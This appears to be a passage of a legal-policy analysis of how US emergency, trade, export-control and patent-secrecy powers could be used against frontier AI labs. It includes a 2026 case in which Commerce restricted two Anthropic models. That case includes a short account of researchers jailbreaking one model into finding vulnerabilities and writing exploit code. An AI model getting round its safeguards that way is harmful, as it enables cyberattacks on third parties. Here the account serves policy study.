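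When it expired on 24 July, the administration replaced it with tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, under section 301 of the same Act. It said those partners hadn't done enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. The 60 account for 99% of American imports, according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). Section 301 requires an investigation first, but courts upheld the tariffs Trump imposed under it in his first term. Kavanaugh had predicted something like this when he wrote that the majority had in essence concluded that the president "checked the wrong statutory box", and that other laws might justify most of the same tariffs.

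IEEPA also kept some of its force in trade cases. In August 2026 the trade court upheld Trump's decision to end the duty exemption for parcels worth $800 or less. The Act lets a president void a "privilege" connected with foreign property, and the judges treated the exemption as one, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *ABD'de mahkeme, Trump'ın düşük değerli gönderilerde tarife muafiyetini kaldırma yetkisini onadı*. Importers therefore had to pay duties because of an IEEPA order, even though presidents can't use the Act to impose tariffs. By the same reasoning, a president might try to void a legal exemption that an AI lab relied on for its foreign business.

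#### The refunds

The government owes importers about $166 billion in tariff refunds. It made the first payments around 11 May 2026 and had returned about $100 billion by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). A company that paid in February 2025 waited at least fifteen months.

The administration wants to refund tariffs only to the importers who sued. Richard Eaton, the trade court judge in charge of the refunds, ruled in March that everyone who paid was entitled to one, and on 8 October the court certified a class action. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the number of importers at more than 330,000. Many are small businesses that can't afford a lawsuit or have had trouble with the online claims system. The government has asked the Federal Circuit to overturn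 the order for universal refunds (Law360, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*).

### The national energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025 under the National Emergencies Act. He cited inadequate supply, high prices and an unreliable grid, and said the country needed more energy to power "the next generation of technology". The order directed agencies to use any emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects. Its definition of energy included critical minerals but not wind or solar power.

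In April 2025 the Interior Department cut some environmental reviews to 14 days and the most detailed ones to about 28. Those reviews had often taken a year or more. Fifteen states sued in May, arguing that the country was producing record amounts of oil and gas and had no emergency. No court appears to have overturned the declaration. The Senate had already rejected a resolution to end it, 52 to 47.

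An administration could prepare to act against AI companies in the same way, by issuing a broad declaration first and deciding later which powers to use.

### Orders to keep power plants running

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a company to generate or deliver electricity during a war or another emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand. The section doesn't require a declared national emergency. In the past, the department used it mostly for short crises such as storms and blackouts.

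On 23 May 2025, the Department of Energy used section 202(c) to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing eight days later. It issued a new order when the first expired in August. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) describes the emergency as a shortage of electricity and generating plants in parts of the Midwest. The department issued similar orders for two units of the Eddystone power station in Pennsylvania and, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

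In April 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to make fuller use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, citing a surge in electricity demand from AI data centres and new factories. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, the department used the section to authorize the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. Consumers Energy, the plant's owner, had planned for years to close the plant, but it complied with the order instead of challenging it, and joined the case only to protect its right to recover the costs from customers. By the end of September 2025, the company put the net cost of running the plant at about $80 million.

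On 11 September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Department of Energy in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a case about an order to keep a Michigan coal plant running. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) report in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* that the vote was 3–0. Judge Cornelia Pillard held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. State regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the plan to replace the plant.

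The ruling set aside only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. The ruling's reasoning should make later orders on similar facts hard to defend, but someone has to challenge each of them.

A frontier lab could quote Pillard's demand for an actual and immediate need, but the rest of her reasoning would be harder to use. She relied heavily on the states' long-standing authority over power plants, and states have no comparable role in deciding which AI models a company may train or sell.

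### Money for minerals, and shares in return

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government expand domestic industry with loans, purchases and promises to buy. In March 2025, Trump gave the Defense Secretary Title III powers over mineral production. He used the energy emergency to waive most of the usual conditions, such as a finding that industry wouldn't provide the capacity in time without help. In July, Congress added $1 billion to carry out the Act.

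That month, the Defense Department made a deal under the Act with MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California. Rare earths go into the magnets in missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and China dominates their production. The department agreed to:

- buy $400 million of preferred stock, which together with a warrant could give it about 15% of the company
- guarantee a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product for ten years
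- make sure that the company could sell all the magnets from a new factory for ten years
- lend $150 million for more processing equipment.

The deal made the government MP's largest shareholder. Title III doesn't expressly mention buying shares, so the legal basis is open to question. But MP wanted the deal, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A competitor or taxpayer who objected would struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require.

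The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel had a different legal basis. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion. Most of that was grant money Intel had been awarded under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but had not yet received, and the rest came from a related programme for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board. Intel had less freedom to refuse than MP, because it needed the money and, two weeks earlier, Trump had called for its chief executive to resign.

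An administration could try a similar bargain with a frontier lab. Title III covers critical technology as well as minerals, so the government could offer to pay for data centres or promise to buy model access in return for shares. This would avoid most of the legal problems of a seizure. A 10% stake wouldn't let officials run the lab, but the government would then be a large shareholder as well as a customer and regulator.

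### Can a president act first and lose later?

One reading of this record is that a president can act first and impose large costs before courts respond. Another is that courts will reject new readings of old statutes. The dates support both:

| Measure | Order | First ruling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-deficit tariffs | 2 April 2025 | Unlawful, 28 May 2025 | The government collected them until the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 |
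| Section 122 tariff | 20 February 2026 | Unlawful, May 2026 | It ran for its full 150 days |
| First Campbell order | 23 May 2025 | Unlawful, 11 September 2026 | It ran its full term, and the department issued another |

The Supreme Court struck down the trade-deficit tariffs 324 days after Trump announced them. The first court to rule found them unlawful after 56 days, but they stayed in force for the remaining 268. The Campbell ruling took 476 days. By comparison, the Supreme Court ended Truman's steel seizure in less than eight weeks.

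A president can also keep some of what he gains from an unlawful order. The administration used the tariffs to get trade deals it valued at trillions of dollars, and the Court didn't cancel those deals. Similarly, a contract that a lab signed under threat of an emergency order might remain in force after the order ended.

Political restraint is not a reliable check on such orders. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues in Axios' *Trump's United States of Emergency* (2025) that habit and self-restraint mostly kept presidents from abusing emergency powers until Trump declared a border-wall emergency in 2019.

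People with more confidence in the courts can point out that the government lost the tariff case at every level, and that the six-justice majority included one Bush appointee and two Trump appointees. The Campbell panel was unanimous. Neither court deferred more to the president on the grounds that he had declared an emergency. A company's lawyers can now tell its board that an order with a weak basis in the statute's text will probably fail in the end. But the parcel ruling shows that courts do accept some new readings, so novelty alone won't defeat an order.

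For a frontier lab, the outcome would depend a lot on whether a judge suspended the order at the start. Courts left the tariffs in place partly because the government could refund the money later. A lab would have a stronger argument for an immediate injunction than the importers had, because a later ruling couldn't restore its lead over competitors or the secrecy of what officials had learned. Judges blocked the first TikTok ban hours before it began, and Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after it sued. However, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's other exclusion during a military conflict, so a lab couldn't count on an injunction when the government said it needed the model for a war.

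## Can export controls be used to withdraw an AI model?

The Commerce Department has already used export controls to withdraw an AI model, though its legal grounds were doubtful. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Full service returned on 1 July, after the company made promises about future releases. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology, but sending a user a chatbot's answer doesn't obviously export the technology that produced it.

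### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

Between 2001 and 2018, export controls on ordinary commercial technology depended on a declared emergency, because Congress had let the previous export law lapse and presidents kept its rules in force under IEEPA. The 2018 Act created a permanent power to control these exports without declaring an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent AI companies the mandatory survey in 2024, runs the controls.

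Under the Act, "technology" roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use something. A company exports an item if it sends or takes it out of the country. It also exports technology or source code if it releases them to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The idea is that a foreign engineer who learns in California how to make a controlled chip can take the knowledge home. The regulations treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Refugees and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

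Usually an exporter looks up the item on a public list, then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. The bureau can bypass the list by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells an exporter that particular exports now need a licence because the bureau has found an unacceptable risk of their ending up in, for example, a missile programme or a foreign military-intelligence service. The exporter gets no hearing and must stop those exports at once. It can apply for a licence, but officials don't have to grant one. They normally have 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president.

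Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In August 2022, for example, Commerce used a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling its best AI chips there. It turned that restriction into a public rule in October.

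The criminal penalties match IEEPA's, including up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting anything the rules cover.

A company has few ways to challenge a control in court. The Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department doesn't have to ask for public comment, and a company can't sue under that law to have a control set aside as arbitrary. TikTok won partly on that ground in December 2020. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as some critics of encryption controls did in the 1990s, or that it clearly exceeds what the Act allows. Courts rarely accept the second argument, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*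 (2025).

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce briefly had a published rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of AI chips but also put the weights of some models on the control list for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting order, except for models whose developers had published the weights and closed models that were weaker than the best open ones.

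Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". The administration promised a replacement but didn't say what form it would take or when it would arrive, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block.

When Commerce wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, the export control list had no entry for model weights. The old rule wouldn't have been enough anyway, because it controlled copies of the weights and didn't stop foreigners from using a model on an American server.

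### How the government took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it for defensive work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the release and received its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

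Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

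The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

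Anthropic's later tests supported its account of what the Amazon report contained. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. That makes the report a weak reason to single out one company's model, though it doesn't prove that Fable was safe, since someone might have found a broader jailbreak later.

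The government gave two different reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security. The first reason is normal for an export control, but the second is a reason to keep the models from everyone, because a hacker in the US can attack a federal network as easily as one abroad.

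### Why did Americans lose access too?

The letter required a licence to export the models anywhere in the world or to transfer them to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. It didn't forbid Americans to use them. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by shutting off both models completely.

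So the order worked as a recall because Anthropic's records didn't show which users were citizens or permanent residents. Commerce has no general power under the Act to stop an American company from serving an American customer in the United States, so a lab that could verify its users' status might keep serving citizens and permanent residents under a similar order. Some companies may now build such checks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider them. The checks would be intrusive, though, because a billing address doesn't distinguish a permanent resident from a student on a visa, and a business customer would have to check its own staff.

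The rule on employees could do more lasting damage to a lab. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the earlier example of a lab with 400 foreign researchers, those without permanent residency would need licences to work on the controlled model.

### Is using a model an export?

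The government's case depends on what it says the company exported:

| Possible export | Who needs a licence to receive it | Government's case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and data centres abroad that store them | Strong |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Weak |

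Model weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone wouldn't have stopped the public from using Fable.

The regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers might qualify. If a model explained how to develop software that the rules already control, the explanation could be controlled technology. However, the letter named the two models without specifying any type of answer. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend the total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so.

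The broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export, conflicts with the bureau's past positions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In 2016 the bureau also said that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, because nothing has revealed the technology to the user.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can partly recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version in the United States as a deemed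 export. The distillation argument seems reasonable for an account that sends millions of systematic queries, but not for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

The House also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have been less necessary if Commerce already had this power, though a vote by one house is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

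#### Problems with the letter

Even if using a model is an export, the two provisions that Lutnick cited didn't fit the order well. The first, the rule on military-intelligence users, concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. The letter also didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The second was a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The Act mentions telling someone that they need a licence as a form of interim control, which helps the government. But the power applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process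 and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The IEEPA exceptions that protected TikTok also apply under the 2018 Act. The Act bars Commerce from restricting items that those exceptions protect, and repeats this for emerging technologies, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA's exception for informational materials as a limit that the export regulations lack. A lab would still have to show that a chatbot's answers or a secret set of weights qualify for an exception, which is as uncertain under this Act as under IEEPA.

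A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that using a hosted model isn't a release of technology, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on either point.

Suing quickly might not have helped Anthropic much. The company's first injunction in the Pentagon dispute took 17 days. At that pace, a suit filed on Monday 15 June would have won an injunction on 2 July, the day after service returned.

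### How did Anthropic get its models back?

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls stayed in place for everyone else. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for its models.

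The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to proactively detect and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

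Anthropic's own account has more detail. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests from programmers. For future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to:

- give officials early access, so they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release
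- quickly report serious jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response
- set aside staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research.

Some of the terms were not new. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. It is therefore unclear from the terms how much Anthropic accepted only under pressure from Commerce. But its main product had been offline for over two weeks, so it was not in a good position to refuse.

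Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the exact commitments are secret, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

### What did the June executive order create?

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a separate, voluntary system. He signed it without a ceremony. According to Newsday, he had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text and worried that it would endanger America's lead over China.

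The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which a lab could choose to:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the lab releases the model to other trusted partners
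- work with officials to pick those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limits only how officials can read section 3. Another clause preserves the powers that other laws give agencies, including export controls. So Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not formally violate the disclaimer Trump signed on 2 June.

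The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether a participating lab can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release.

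#### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience came closer to what the order described. On 26 June, the company confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organizations. It acted under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

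No is-informed letter to OpenAI has become public. OpenAI may have thought cooperating was the quickest way to a wide release. The government had also forced its main competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could lead to something worse than a delay.

### Is this a licensing system?

The administration says the review isn't mandatory, and formally that's correct. A lab that doesn't need to export anything can release a model without asking anyone, and no statute makes it a crime to skip the review. The White House described the order as a way for labs to share models voluntarily, and Sacks called the controls on Anthropic a reluctant last resort. As another Just Security article points out, the administration would also have needed a statute to create a mandatory system, and the order doesn't invoke one.

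Critics on the left and right say the framework is licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was setting up an involuntary approval system, and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. On this view, calling the framework voluntary makes no difference if a lab expects severe consequences for releasing a model that officials dislike.

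The critics are right about the pressure on labs, but "licensing" makes the system sound more orderly than it is. A normal licence has published conditions, and a company that meets them can rely on it. If the account given to Reuters is correct, Anthropic had the government's approval to release Fable but had to withdraw it three days later. Labs under this system therefore bear much of the burden of licensing but can't rely on the approval they get.

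Export controls also put the most pressure on labs that have many foreign customers and keep their weights secret. They can stop a lab from publishing weights if they are imposed in time, but the developer can't take back copies once the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Informal pressure may therefore give a government more influence over the labs that guard their models most carefully.

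### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed a broader set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no obvious legal penalty in itself. If a company falsely told the public that it had kept one, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, but merely missing a deadline probably wouldn't break any law.

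A company that wanted to withdraw from a voluntary promise would still have to consider its other dealings with the government. A chipmaker needs export licences for some of its foreign sales. Other technology companies depend on federal contracts, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 procurement law gives agencies wide freedom to exclude a supplier. The labs know that an is-informed letter can arrive with little warning. None of these powers was designed to enforce a voluntary promise, and a company might win in court if it could prove that officials had used one to punish it. But officials can cite national security and keep the evidence secret, so this would be hard to prove before the harm was done.

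## Can the government order AI inventions kept secret?

The government can order an AI invention kept secret if someone applies for a patent on it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can have the patent office withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, without a declared emergency or a judge's approval. But the Act doesn't cover a lab that never applies for a patent, and a frontier lab's most valuable property, such as its model weights, doesn't normally appear in patent applications.

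To get a patent, an inventor must publish enough detail for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for about 20 years. Officials in both world wars worried about this publication, so Congress allowed temporary secrecy orders. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review note, that peace with Japan would have ended the Second World War orders and disclosed the inventions. Congress instead made the system permanent.

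### How a secrecy order works

1. An inventor applies for a patent. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application on arrival, including provisional ones, according to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023).
2. If disclosure might harm national security, the office shows the application to defence agencies. Within the Pentagon, the Defense Technology Security Administration circulates it and returns a joint recommendation, as DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* describes.
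3. If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.
4. The order lasts for up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy.

The statute doesn't give the inventor a hearing before the order. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that "detrimental" is a lower standard than the one for classifying information. If the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research, the agency only has to think that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

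Under section 181 of the U.S. Code's patent title, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a secrecy order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Some current emergencies are decades old, so on a literal reading every order could last for decades without renewal. The patent office doesn't seem to read the law that way, because its manual mentions only one-year periods. One possible reason is that a president has to name the emergency powers he is using. A president who wanted to spare agencies the yearly review could probably cite section 181 under an existing emergency.

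Orders come in three types, which USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* defines:

| Type | What it covers | What the applicant may still do | New orders, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| I | Unclassified critical technology with military or space uses | Use and share it fairly widely within export rules, and seek patents in 18 allied countries | 145 |
| II | Classified or classifiable information, if the owner has a Pentagon security agreement | Share it under the rules for classified information | 103 |
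| III | Other cases, including orders requested by agencies outside the Pentagon | Tell nobody new without written consent, though many orders include a permit that relaxes this | 108 |

### How many orders are there, and do any cover AI?

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year and rescinded 40. New orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 125 in 2023, then almost tripled in 2024. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders that year and the Air Force for 113. None of the 2024 orders went to private inventors with no government connection, who had received 76 over the previous four years.

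Less official sources give figures for 2025. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, puts the total at 6,543 secrecy orders, with 18 new orders on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article evidently updated since, gives 102 new orders and 30 rescissions, which would produce the same total.

The office receives about 600,000 applications each year, and even in 2024 only about one in 1,700 ended in a secrecy order. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of only about 50 orders a year, which is much closer to the 2020 number than to the 2024 one.

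Nobody outside the government can say how many orders concern AI, because the figures aren't broken down by technology. The office's screening list of sensitive subjects is also secret. Nestor reports that the last version released in full, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats, and that the government blacked out nearly all the detail in the 2009 version. No order against a frontier lab appears to have become public, but given the secrecy, this is weak evidence that none exists.

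### A more efficient training algorithm

A lab might discover a training algorithm that halves the compute a model needs. A training run that took 90 days on 45,000 accelerators would then take 45 days. Defence officials might worry that a Chinese lab could use the algorithm to get around American limits on chip exports, since the lab would need only half as many chips.

The lab applies for a patent on 1 March 2027. The first sign of a problem might be that its filing receipt lacks the usual licence to file abroad. In July, the lab receives a Type III secrecy order with no permit.

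The order covers the algorithm as well as the patent application. The lab can't publish a paper on the algorithm, release the code, or explain it to anyone who didn't already know it, including its own staff. If 60 of the lab's 2,000 researchers knew about the algorithm in July, the lab can't tell the other 1,940 without the government's permission. Running the code on rented servers might also violate the order if the cloud company's staff could read it.

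However, the Act punishes disclosure, not use, so the 60 researchers could keep training models with the algorithm. The lab could probably also sell access to those models, because a chatbot's answers don't normally reveal how the lab trained it. If a lab had never planned to publish, the order might harm its internal research more than its sales.

Foreign staff would cause another problem. The patent office's manual requires the lab to warn any US citizen who has learned of the invention in the United States about the order and the penalties. If a foreign national has learned of it, the lab must give the patent office that person's name and what they know, and must not mention the order to them. If 12 of the 60 researchers were foreign nationals, the lab would have to stop them from discussing their own work without telling them why.

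#### Challenging the order

While the secrecy order is in force, an examiner with a security clearance assesses the application in a secure location, according to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*. If the algorithm qualifies for a patent, the office tells the lab so and suspends the case. Until the order ends, the lab has no patent to stop a rival from using the algorithm.

The lab can petition the commissioner to rescind the order. It would have a good argument if someone had already published the algorithm, because secrecy would then be futile. The lab could also offer to delete the sensitive details, if a skilled person could still use the invention from the remaining text. But the office forwards these petitions to the defence agency for a decision, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), so the agency that wanted the order largely judges the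 petition against it. The office expects only about five petitions for rescission a year, and 20 for permission to disclose or for a change to the order.

If the petition fails, the lab has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Hansen says an inventor can't simply ask a court to lift an order. A constitutional challenge may be possible, but Nestor finds inventors rarely go to court over secrecy orders.

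A researcher who knowingly and wilfully disclosed the algorithm could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, though general federal sentencing law can raise the fine. The patent office could also declare the invention abandoned. The lab would then lose the patent and any claim for compensation.

#### Getting compensated

The lab can claim compensation for the damage that secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the algorithm after learning of it from the patent application. It first asks the agency that requested the order. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the lab can sue for the rest. So if the agency thought $40 million was fair and the lab wanted $200 million, the agency could pay $30 million and the lab could sue for the other $170 million.

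A company can apply for compensation only after the patent office finds that its invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, and courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics by itself. An agency could therefore order a lab to keep an algorithm secret, and the lab would have no claim under the Act if the algorithm turned out to be unpatentable.

Inventors also struggle to prove damage when they can't show the invention to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States*, the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could count as damage but, after a trial, rejected the inventor's evidence as speculative, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the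 right to compensation "appears more illusory than real". A frontier lab would have better records and lawyers than most inventors, but it would still have to estimate what rivals would have paid for an invention they had never seen.

### Could a lab avoid the Act by not filing?

Yes, but an order under the Invention Secrecy Act requires a patent application, and the Act doesn't let the government make anyone apply for one. A lab can instead keep an algorithm as a trade secret, which is information that its owner protects and that has commercial value because others don't know it. The government might learn about the algorithm through a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but this wouldn't let it issue a secrecy order.

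The Act is even less likely to cover model weights. A patent application for a training algorithm would describe the method without listing the weights it produces. A secrecy order might stop the lab from releasing a model in the unlikely case that its weights revealed the secret method, but otherwise officials who wanted to restrict weights would have to use export controls.

A lab could also try to avoid a secrecy order by publishing before it applies for a patent. An order covers only what someone has put in an application, and publication usually makes secrecy pointless. Nestor quotes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who said in 1979 that if an inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries are stricter, so the lab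 might lose the chance to patent its algorithm abroad. More importantly, publishing would give the algorithm to the lab's competitors.

The Act also restricts filing abroad. An applicant needs a licence to file in another country for an invention made in the United States, unless it filed a US application at least six months earlier and received no secrecy order. According to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses*, this applies even if the inventor never files in the United States. An inventor who files without a licence can lose the American patent, and doing so wilfully carries the same criminal penalty as breaking a secrecy order. But a lab wouldn't need an American licence for an invention its London staff made there, and the patent office wouldn't show the resulting US application to defence agencies. Britain has its own secrecy law for patents, so the lab might face a British order.

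#### When someone else finds the same method

Several labs often work on the same problem, so a rival might well discover the algorithm independently. If the lab had kept it as a trade secret, it would have no legal claim against the rival. The rival could even patent the algorithm and sue the lab, although the lab may have a defence if it had used the method commercially for at least a year before the rival filed.

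If the first lab was under a secrecy order, the result would depend on what the rival did:

- If the rival applied for an American patent, its application would fall within the existing order, because the order also covers other applications that contain a significant part of the invention.
- If the rival knew nothing of the order and published a paper, it would commit no crime under the Act, which punishes only people who know about the order.
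- If the rival was abroad and had no connection with the lab, American officials would have little hope of stopping it.

After publication, the first lab could petition for rescission, but it would have to stay silent until the government agreed. For a while, it might be the only leading lab that couldn't discuss a method everyone was using. A secrecy order therefore works best on an invention that nobody else is likely to make soon, and AI training methods don't fit that description well.

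### The cipher cases of 1978

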